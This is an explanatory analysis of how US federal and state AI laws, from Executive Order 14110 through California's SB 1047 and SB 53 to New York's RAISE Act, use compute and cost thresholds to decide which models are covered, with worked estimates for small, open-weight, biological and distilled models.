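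The order's definition excluded small models regardless of their capabilities. A model had to meet every condition, so an 8-billion-parameter model that gave a novice real help with a biological weapon would have matched the order's first example of danger and still fallen outside the definition. The size condition was also vague. A model with 70 billion parameters clearly met it and one with 8 billion clearly did not, but a lawyer could argue either way about one with 15 billion. Because the condition covered the parameters a model "contains", a mixture-of-experts model was measured by all its parameters, including those idle for any given token.

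For general-purpose models, the size condition had almost no practical effect while the compute threshold stood at 10^26, because small models do not get near that figure in practice. The condition would have mattered if the government had later become worried about small models. The Secretary could have lowered the compute threshold to 10^24 or 10^23, but the reporting duty would still have applied only to developers of dual-use foundation models. The definition of that term excluded small models, and changing it would have taken another presidential order.

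### The biological threshold

The order is the only AI rule that set a much lower threshold for a specialised kind of model. Developers had to report a model trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences, if its training used more than 10^23 operations. The order contains no explanation of that figure.

A training run of 10^23 operations uses little compute. About 530 A100 chips could finish it in a week at top speed. If Heim and Koessler's cost estimate for a 10^25 run scales down in proportion to compute, renting the chips would cost about $70,000. The European Commission later chose the same threshold for ordinary general-purpose models, which have no safety duties.

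Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models and their training compute, looked for models that the threshold would cover. Its *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified one model above the threshold and more than a dozen others within a factor of ten of it. The first two rows below list the models known to have crossed the threshold.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the biological threshold? |
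|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (proteins) | About 6 × 10^23 | Yes |
| ESM3 (proteins) | At least 2.5 × 10^23, probably above 6 × 10^23 | Yes |
| ESM2-15B (proteins) | Between 10^22 and 10^23 | No |
| Galactica-120B (mostly text) | More than 10^23 | Probably exempt, because biology was a minority of its data |

xTrimoPGLM-100B came from Tsinghua University and BioMap Research, a Chinese company, which finished training it in June 2023, four months before the order. Its developers were outside the reach of a reporting system built for American companies.

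ESM3 is the more relevant case. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, released it in 2024, while the order was in force. According to NVIDIA's *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design*, ESM3 has 98 billion parameters and took roughly 25 times as much compute as ESM2. Since ESM2's largest version used at least 10^22 FLOP, ESM3 used at least 2.5 × 10^23. NVIDIA, which invested in EvolutionaryScale, also described this as the most compute ever used for a biological foundation model, which would be more than xTrimoPGLM-100B used.

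This had little visible effect, and any report on ESM3 would have been confidential. In their announcement, Biohub's *ESM3*, the developers voluntarily committed to transparency and accountability. They also wrote their own framework for responsible development. When the Commerce Department proposed permanent reporting rules in September 2024, it left biological models to "a separate survey", and the order was revoked four months later.

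It is also unclear whether the biological threshold covered models outside the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. A model trained only on protein sequences was not trained on broad data, and few people would call it useful in a wide range of contexts. Yet the interim thresholds applied to "any model" above them. If that wording overrode the definition, the biological threshold was the only part of the order that could apply to a small model. A model with 7 billion parameters would cross it after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens.

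The word "primarily" left a larger gap. Epoch AI pointed out that a general-purpose model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically uses around 10 trillion tokens of training data. Even if its developer added all of the roughly 7 billion protein sequences in public databases, biology would still be a minority of the data. Such a model might match or exceed the specialised ones at biological tasks, but its developer would have to report it only if training used more than 10^26 FLOP.

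Heim and Koessler doubted whether a compute threshold suits biology. Researchers have not established that more compute reliably improves tools that do one job, such as predicting the shape of a protein, and data quality matters much more. These tools also need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would apply to a great many laboratories. Heim and Koessler thought a threshold could make more sense for large language models trained on biological sequences, though the evidence for these models is also thin.

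Later data support part of this criticism. According to Epoch AI, the most compute-intensive protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the specialised protein models, so even the lower threshold applied mainly to protein language models. The pace of growth is less certain. Epoch AI's first analysis, which covered nearly a hundred models, found that training compute was rising eight- to tenfold a year. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, which drew on a database of more than 360 models, reported rapid scaling from 2017 to 2021 and a marked slowdown afterwards. If the later finding is right, the threshold would have continued to cover only a handful of models for some time.

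The code and parameters of most of the biological models in Epoch AI's first database were free to download. The government learns little from a report on how a company protects its parameters if the company publishes them.

### The reporting rule proposed in September 2024

The January 2024 survey happened only once, but on 11 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed regular reporting. Each quarter, an American company, university or individual would have to notify the Bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that it had under way or planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then send questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer. A developer with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

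The proposal kept the order's threshold for general models and its definition, including the reference to tens of billions of parameters. For clusters, it raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and no longer required the machines to be in one data centre. It also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as in the 6ND formula.

The Bureau estimated in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them large and well funded, and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. It used these figures to certify that the rule would not burden small businesses. It also noted that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the proposal would have changed nothing for developers of small models.

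### The diffusion rule and open weights

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration also used the 10^26 threshold in export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, covered advanced chips and, for the first time, the parameters of AI models. A company would need a licence to send abroad the parameters of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Bureau would normally refuse the licence, except for exports to close allies of the United States. Customers abroad could still use the model over the internet.

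The Bureau exempted models below 10^26 because it judged that the government could no longer control them. Copies were stored all over the world, and foreign developers offered similar models. The Bureau acknowledged that models below the threshold had already shown "concerning capabilities".

The control did not apply to open-weight models of any size. The Bureau of Industry and Security knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and considered the best of them weaker than the best closed models. It also concluded that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now". Small research groups use them to study safety, small companies build products such as translation software on them, and outsiders can examine their risks. The government would keep checking whether that conclusion still held. A small open model was therefore exempt both because it used little compute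 and because its developer had published its weights. Executive Order 14110 had no exemption for open models, so the developer of one trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to report it.

The rule also tied the threshold for closed models to progress in open ones. It exempted any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best-performing open model on a combination of widely used benchmarks, even if that open model didn't have the most parameters or use the most training compute. For example, if matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with less than that would need no licence, since anyone who wanted such abilities could download the open model instead. Developers could apply the test themselves or rely on an opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

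This meant the threshold would rise as stronger open models were released. The release of one strong open model, in any country, would have loosened the control on every closed model of similar ability, even if no official had decided that those abilities had become safe. This makes sense for an export control, which achieves nothing if a foreign buyer can get an equivalent elsewhere. It would be a poor approach for a safety rule, because a dangerous ability becomes more concerning as it spreads.

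Another clause exempted people from the control if they trained a model's published parameters further, kept the result private and stayed within a compute limit for the extra training. The limit was 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. Either amount is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. Even 2 × 10^25 operations is enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on another 400 trillion tokens.

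### Revocation and withdrawal

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148, according to the US Code notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. Another order that month, published in the Federal Register (2025), required the president's advisers to review all agency actions taken under the revoked order. The revocation also removed the instruction to write the proposed reporting rule, whose public comment period had closed only three months earlier.

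The diffusion rule lasted slightly longer because it rested on a different statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Bureau began to rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

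The next presidential order on testing advanced models came in June 2026. It asks companies to submit models voluntarily and selects models based on their "advanced cyber capabilities", according to *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026). California, New York and Illinois adopted Executive Order 14110's 10^26 threshold in their laws, but not its lower threshold for biological models.

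## Why did California's SB 1047 combine compute with cost, and why was it vetoed?

California's Senate Bill 1047 combined a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with a minimum training cost of $100 million to keep start-ups and smaller models out of its scope. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 with the same compute threshold as Executive Order 14110. The bill initially also covered models trained with less compute if they could match the performance of a 10^26 model of 2024. In June, Wiener dropped that clause and added the cost test. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly because it left out smaller models.

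The bill required much more of developers than the executive order did. Before training a "covered model", a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year.

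Developers of other models had none of these duties. Only the whistleblower rules extended beyond covered models, protecting employees of a covered model's developer who reported a critical risk from any model.

### The clause on equivalent performance

As introduced on 7 February, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to models that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on common benchmarks. It also applied to models that fell short on a specific benchmark but had similar general capability. Neither of these last two clauses set a minimum size or cost, so a small model that performed well enough would have been a covered model.

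By 20 March, Wiener had merged the performance tests into one. The 16 April version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered any model trained with enough compute that it was likely to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. In effect, this was a compute threshold that fell as training methods improved. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance every year, the threshold would have fallen from 10^26 operations in 2024 to about 6 × 10^24 in 2028. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens would have just exceeded it, at 6.5 × 10^24 operations.

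The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, describes the performance clause as a response to critics who expected a fixed compute threshold to become inadequate as training became more efficient. Wiener argued for 10^26 operations on the grounds that this exceeded the compute of any existing model. Safety tests had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities in models trained with about 10^25 operations, so he thought it prudent to start testing at the next order of magnitude. The performance clause applied the same reasoning to later models that reached that level of performance with less compute. Its standard was fixed at 2024 performance, whereas the AI Act compares a model with the most advanced models of the day.

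But the clause was hard to apply. The Senate Judiciary Committee found the definition unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Many of the duties began before training, so developers also had to predict a model's performance. A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the definition gave developers little certainty. It also argued that smaller or weaker models could pose much greater risks than large ones, so a definition based on size was both too broad and too narrow. Newsom made a similar argument in September.

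### Why Wiener replaced it with a cost test

On 20 May, Wiener responded to a wave of criticism on social media with *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024). He wrote that the bill applied only to models trained with 10^26 operations "or those with similar capabilities", which he said cost more than $100 million at the time. He acknowledged concerns that the wording could burden academics and smaller developers, and said he was considering changes to the definition. The Senate passed the bill the next day by 32 votes to 1, with the performance clause still in it.

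Wiener announced the change at a town hall soon afterwards, saying "We're not looking to cover startups" or people creating smaller models, according to Transformer's report *Wiener*. On 5 June the California Legislature published the amended bill, which removed the performance clause and added the $100 million test. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that critics had feared the clause would gradually bring smaller models under the law. Supporters of regulation complained that a law limited to the largest and best-funded models would be weaker and become outdated sooner.

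The cost test could assure small developers that the bill would not cover them, which the compute threshold could not do. A start-up might not know whether its model would match an unspecified set of benchmarks, but it would know that it did not have $100 million to spend on chips. With the cost test, however, the bill could no longer cover a small model on the basis of its capabilities.

Later that month the bill also lost its "limited duty exemption", which let a developer avoid most of the duties by certifying that a covered model had no hazardous capabilities. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed it, partly because developers had to make this judgement before the model existed. The final definition of a covered model depended entirely on compute and cost, although the duties still depended on risk.

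| Version (2024) | Models covered | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 10^26 operations, or similar benchmark performance or general capability | None |
| 20 March to May | More than 10^26 operations, or enough compute to match a 10^26 model of 2024 | None |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations | More than $100 million |
| 18 June, committee's proposed amendments | As on 5 June, plus covered models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | More than $100 million for the original training; none for fine-tuning |
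| Final text, passed on 28 and 29 August | As on 18 June | More than $100 million for the original training; more than $10 million for fine-tuning |

### The final tests and who could revise them

The final text of SB 1047 defined two kinds of covered model. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The second was a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Fine-tuning a small model could not produce a covered model under the second test, because the original model had to be covered already.

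A small model distilled from a covered model would probably also have fallen outside the bill. The bill regulated "covered model derivatives", but defined them as copies of a covered model, modified or not. A distilled model has its own parameters, so it is hard to call it a copy.

Under the bill, California's Government Operations Agency would update both compute thresholds every year from 2027. It would have to consider how much compute had gone into covered models likely to cause critical harm, similar federal thresholds, and the views of academics, industry and the open-source community. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have to approve each change. If the agency adopted no rule by January 2027, the original figures would apply until it did.

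The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) gives reasons for moving the thresholds in either direction. Better data and model design might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations capable of critical harm. Alternatively, 10^26 models might prove harmless, and testing them all would overwhelm the regulator once models of 10^28 or 10^29 operations existed.

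The agency could not change the dollar amounts, which would rise only with consumer prices. The committee presented this as a reassurance to industry, but also foresaw that the legislature would have to change the law if models trained with 10^26 operations became dangerous and cost less than $100 million to train.

### How falling prices would have raised the threshold

The cost test used the developer's reasonable assessment of the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. A company that owned its chips therefore had to use the rental price instead of its own costs. Spending on staff, data and failed experiments did not count.

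Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, a plausible rate for the generation after Nvidia's A100. In an hour it performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations, so a run of 10^26 takes:

10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million and the model is covered. Below about $1.43 per chip-hour, the same run costs less than $100 million and the model is exempt, even though its parameters, training data and capabilities are the same. Faster chips at the same hourly price have the same effect, because the run takes fewer hours.

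| Price per chip-hour | Cost of a 10^26 run | Compute that $100 million buys | Smallest training run covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $140 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $1.43 | $100 million | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 |

The $1.00 row matches Heim and Koessler's estimate that a 10^26 run cost about $70 million in 2024. If they were right and Wiener's figure of more than $100 million was too high, the cost test would have exempted some models above 10^26 operations from the start. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years, as a finding they cite suggests, a run that cost $140 million in 2024 would cost $100 million about a year later and $35 million by 2028. The inflation adjustment would also have raised the minimum cost at which the bill covered a model. Cheaper compute would have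 lowered the maximum civil penalty for a first violation, which was 10% of the cost of the computing power.

The fine-tuning test was less sensitive to prices. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations takes about 21 million chip-hours, which cost $42 million at $2 per chip-hour. The cost would fall below the $10 million minimum only if the price dropped below about 48 cents.

The minimum cost also limited how many models the agency could add by lowering the compute threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, lowering it to 10^24 operations would have added only models trained with between 7.2 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, because anything smaller would still have cost less than $100 million. The 30-billion-parameter model above would cost about $9 million to train at that price, and would reach $100 million only if a chip-hour cost about $22.

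A minimum cost makes sense if the aim is to spare developers who can't afford compliance, and Inside Global Tech described its purpose as excluding models developed by small companies. But cost is a poor measure of danger, because as training methods improve, a model trained with 10^26 operations becomes more capable and costs less to train.

### Open models and fine-tuned derivatives

The bill did not exempt open models, so the developer of a covered open-weight model would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause critical harm. Opponents argued that this duty was unworkable once anyone could download and alter the model's parameters.

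The California Chamber of Commerce wanted liability to rest with the user who intended harm, because a developer could not foresee or block every use. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that other opponents feared Meta and similar companies would stop publishing their models to avoid liability, leaving start-ups that could not afford to train a model from scratch with nothing to build on. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), all of which publish or host open software and models, wrote to Wiener that they supported the bill's aims but wanted changes to avoid harming the open-source community. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* argued that the crucial point was that the rules extended to models other people made by fine-tuning.

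Wiener replied in his open letter that almost all developers of open models would have no duties. The duty to be able to shut a model down applied only while the developer possessed it, and he considered this limit easier on open developers than on closed ones. He also noted that he had rejected proposals for a licensing system and automatic liability.

Supporters were less willing to compromise on fine-tuning. In his TheZvi blog post *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who backed the bill, argued that ending a developer's responsibility as soon as someone fine-tuned the model would amount to having no rules for open models. A developer could add safeguards that were trivial to remove and then disclaim responsibility for the result.

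Wiener's amendments tried to use compute to divide responsibility between a model's original developer and those who fine-tuned it. In the June version, anyone who fine-tuned a model with more than 25% of its original training compute took over responsibility for the result. The Assembly committee replaced the percentage with 3 × 10^25 operations, but doubted that the original developer could guarantee the safety of a model fine-tuned with less compute than that. OpenAI reported that fine-tuning began to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, or about 65 million times as many.

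Given those figures, the developer of an open model could not rely on safeguards that fine-tuning might remove. Before releasing the parameters, it would have needed good evidence that the model could not materially help anyone cause a critical harm, even after modification. This would have been hard to show for a very capable model, so opponents had reason to expect that some companies would keep their best models closed. Supporters could answer that the public most needed protection from those models.

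The August amendments made more concessions. According to Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, someone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would never count as a developer, and no agency could change that figure. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The original developer would be liable only if its model had materially enabled the harm, so it would not be liable for harm caused by someone who could just as easily have built a dangerous model without it.

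The final wording may have been a bigger concession than Wiener intended. It listed a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it excluded nearly all fine-tuned copies, including those made cheaply to remove safeguards. This was probably a drafting error. A court might have rejected the literal reading because the bill still required developers to assess the risks of post-training modifications, which it defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

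No open-weight model of 2024 is known to have met the compute test. Llama 3.1 405B used about 4 × 10^25 operations, less than half the required compute, and training it would have cost about $56 million at $2 per chip-hour. The dispute was therefore about future large models. The bill would have affected small open models only indirectly, if their developers lost access to larger models that they used as a starting point or to help train their own.

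### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He said smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous, while the bill held back useful innovation.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, yet applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of large systems. He wanted regulation to be based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe and said that a state law might be justified if Congress did not act. With the veto, he announced a review of the risks by academics, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, according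 to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

Newsom described the bill's scope correctly, since by September none of its provisions could apply to a small model, however dangerous. But he cited no test results and no small model that had shown dangerous capabilities, although he faulted the bill for lacking an empirical basis.

An earlier version of the bill would have met part of Newsom's objection. Its performance clause covered smaller models once they matched a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, but Wiener removed it to address complaints that the bill might reach too far. The clause would still have missed dangerous specialised models that did badly on general benchmarks. For such models, Wiener could have copied the executive order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, but the bill never included one.

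### Could the bill have been widened later?

Even if Newsom had signed the bill, California would have needed a new statute to cover models that cost $1 million or $10 million to train, just as it did after the veto. The agency's annual revisions could change only the compute thresholds, not the $100 million minimum training cost. This weakens one reply to Newsom, that the state could have signed the bill and extended it to smaller models once there was evidence against them.

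Signing the bill might still have made it easier to extend the rules to small models later. California would have had audit rules, a board with experts on weapons and cybersecurity, and several years of safety reports from the largest developers. Regulators would have learned something from these about which capabilities to look for in smaller models. But the same duties would have required developers with very little money to get annual outside audits, so the legislature would have needed lighter rules or a trigger based on capability.

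Newsom's critics also replied that if small models may be dangerous too, the state should regulate more models, and the veto left it regulating none. They argued that regulating only the large, dangerous models would be better than that. Wiener said the veto left companies building the technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Legal Dive reported. California Compute's *SB 1047 veto* granted that the small-model argument had some surface appeal, but concluded that none of Newsom's objections justified the veto and that some undermined his own commitment to safety.

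This reply is persuasive unless partial regulation itself does harm. Newsom suggested that the bill could make the public complacent about small models and slow useful work on large ones. Complacency seems a weak ground for a veto, because he could have signed the bill and stated publicly what it left out. Slowing useful work is a more serious objection, but it would apply even if every small model were harmless. It also counts against the broader coverage that his argument about small models implies.

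Regulating uses, as Newsom preferred, also works poorly against the harms this bill addressed. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, another sponsor, had pointed out at Wiener's town hall that using a model for mass murder was already illegal and that this would not stop a terrorist group. Mowshowitz objected in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, on his blog TheZvi, that nobody could enforce limits on use against the users of a dangerous system or against the system itself. Rules about use suit hiring or lending, where the state can identify the company making the decision, but they offer little protection against an anonymous person who has downloaded a model.

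A year after the veto, Newsom signed the bill's successor, SB 53, which dropped the training-cost test but still left small models out.

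## Which models do the state laws of California, New York and Illinois leave out?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois leave out every model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, regardless of its capabilities or developer. New York and Illinois copied their definitions almost word for word from California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The RAISE Act that New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered some smaller models distilled from a frontier model, but an amendment removed that clause in March 2026. None of the three laws has an exemption for open-weight models.

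### Definitions and tiers in SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has four definitions that decide who has duties:

- A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
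- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, and who has used or intends to use that much compute.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The laws probably do not cover a model trained only on protein sequences, whatever its size, because its data set is not broad. Few general models exceed the compute threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful so far and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

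The duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
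- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

| Duty under SB 53 | Developer with no model above 10^26 | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | No | Yes, basic facts only | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments |
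| Report critical safety incidents to the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | No | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | No | Yes, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule |
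| Pay civil penalties for violations | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |

A start-up that uses investors' money to train a model with more than 10^26 operations is in the middle column. Its transparency report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use, none of which concerns dangerous capabilities. The start-up must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. But the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so California cannot use it to fine a start-up that fails to report, though employees can still sue over retaliation.

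A large frontier developer's framework must explain how it handles ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, what it does about them and how it uses outside evaluators. The law sets no standards for these explanations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, calls this a "very light-touch approach". A developer must follow the framework it publishes, but no clause stops it from releasing a model that does badly in the developer's own tests.

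The committee also lists the concessions Senator Wiener made to reduce opposition. He dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold.

### Below the threshold

A developer that has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations has no duties under SB 53. The law's definitions of harm also depend on this compute threshold, because both "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" refer to a frontier model. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter open model gave someone expert help with a toxin that killed 60 people. Under the statute, this would be neither a catastrophic risk nor a critical safety incident, and the state's system for reporting such incidents would not be meant for it. SB 53 only encourages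 frontier developers to report incidents that involve their non-frontier models. The Illinois law does the same, but New York's omits this provision.

California's whistleblower rules are a small exception. They define catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model, perhaps because the bill originally had a different scope. A company that has trained a frontier model and also publishes small open ones therefore cannot lawfully punish a safety employee for warning the Attorney General that one of the small models could cause a catastrophe. The rules do not protect employees of companies that make only small models. Illinois defines the risk by reference to frontier models throughout, so its whistleblower rules do not cover small models.

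In its findings, the California Legislature acknowledged that the models its law leaves out, those from smaller companies or behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this might require more legislation. It also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. For now, the law provides only for a yearly review of the definitions, which ends in a recommendation to the Legislature.

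Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for covering only the largest models. SB 53 does the same, yet he signed it and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, called it a blueprint for other states. He had also complained that strict rules would slow useful work, but that concern applies much less to SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. This probably explains his change of mind better than anything SB 53 does about small models.

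### Open-weight models above the threshold

SB 53 treats publishing a frontier model's weights as deployment, because it defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to modify or copy. The developer must publish its transparency report by the time it releases the weights, and a large developer must also follow its framework.

Open developers can meet these duties more easily than those of SB 1047. They do not have to prevent harm from versions that other people make, and the framework's section on protecting weights covers only unreleased ones. The reporting duty is harder to apply to open models, because one kind of critical safety incident is an unauthorised modification of the weights that leads to death or injury, and an open licence authorises nearly all modifications. If someone removed a model's safeguards and a person was hurt, the event would have to count as another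 kind of incident, such as harm from a catastrophic risk.

The law excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that another open model gives the same one. The export controls of January 2025, by contrast, exempted closed models once an open model matched them.

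### Counting compute after the first run

The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning totals 1.1 × 10^26, so it is a frontier model. It would not be one if the law counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler advised.

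The laws are less clear about models that one company trains and another modifies. If a company takes an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own, the total is above the threshold, so the result appears to be a frontier model. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the definition, and this company used only a fifth of that amount. It is therefore probably not a frontier developer. Otherwise, a student who fine-tuned a published frontier model on a single chip would become one too. On this reading, neither company is a frontier developer, because the original developer is also below the threshold. The AI Act's one-third rule leaves a similar gap.

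SB 53 does not address several matters that the European Commission's guidelines settle, such as discarded training runs and the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

### Distilled models under California's definition

SB 53 also doesn't mention distillation or a teacher model's compute. For example, a teacher might use 500 billion parameters per token and train on 40 trillion tokens, and a student with 8 billion parameters might then train on 1 trillion tokens of the teacher's output.

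| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Generating the text | 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12 | 10^24 |
| Training the teacher | 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) | 1.2 × 10^26 |

The first two steps together come to about 1% of the threshold. The student would be a frontier model only if the compute used to train the teacher counted towards the student's total.

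A lawyer who wanted to count the teacher's training compute toward a distilled model would have to argue that distillation is a "material modification" of the teacher, the "preceding foundation model". That reading is strained, because distillation leaves the teacher unchanged and trains a separate set of parameters. The argument is stronger for a pruned model, which a developer makes by deleting some of a large model's parameters and retraining the rest. Because the pruned model starts from the large model's parameters, the compute used to train the large model arguably counts.

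SB 53 almost certainly doesn't cover an ordinary distilled model, even if a large frontier developer made it from its own best model. The law requires the developer's framework to cover only its frontier models. New York's legislature wrote a separate clause to cover distilled models and then removed it, which supports this reading.

### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Hochul signed it on 19 December. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text she signed, defined two kinds of frontier model. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as in SB 1047. The second was a model made by "knowledge distillation" from a model of the first kind, at a compute cost above $5 million.

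The Act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. Compute cost included only the final training run, at cloud prices as in SB 1047, so it probably excluded the cost of generating the larger model's output.

New York's RAISE Act is the only American frontier law to have tied a developer's duties for a small model to the model it was distilled from. Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the clause was meant to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models this way.

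The clause would have covered fewer small models than this suggests. At $2 an hour for the chip from the previous section, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. A model with 30 billion parameters reaches that figure after training on 20 trillion tokens, and one with 8 billion parameters after 75 trillion.

The Act's duties also applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Distilled models counted towards that sum, but a company that made only distilled models at $6 million each would have had to train 17 of them before it had any duties. DeepSeek would have been covered only if its spending on qualifying models exceeded $100 million.

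The table compares four hypothetical models. The last column applies equally to SB 53 and the Illinois law.

| Model | Training compute and cost | RAISE Act as signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, distilled on 1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^22; about $67,000 at $2 per chip-hour | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |
| 8 billion parameters, distilled on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23; about $1 million at $2 | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |
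| 30 billion parameters, distilled on 36 trillion tokens | 6.5 × 10^24; about $9 million at $2 | Frontier model | Not a frontier model |
| Large model trained from scratch when chips cost $1 per hour | 1.2 × 10^26; about $83 million | Not a frontier model | Frontier model |

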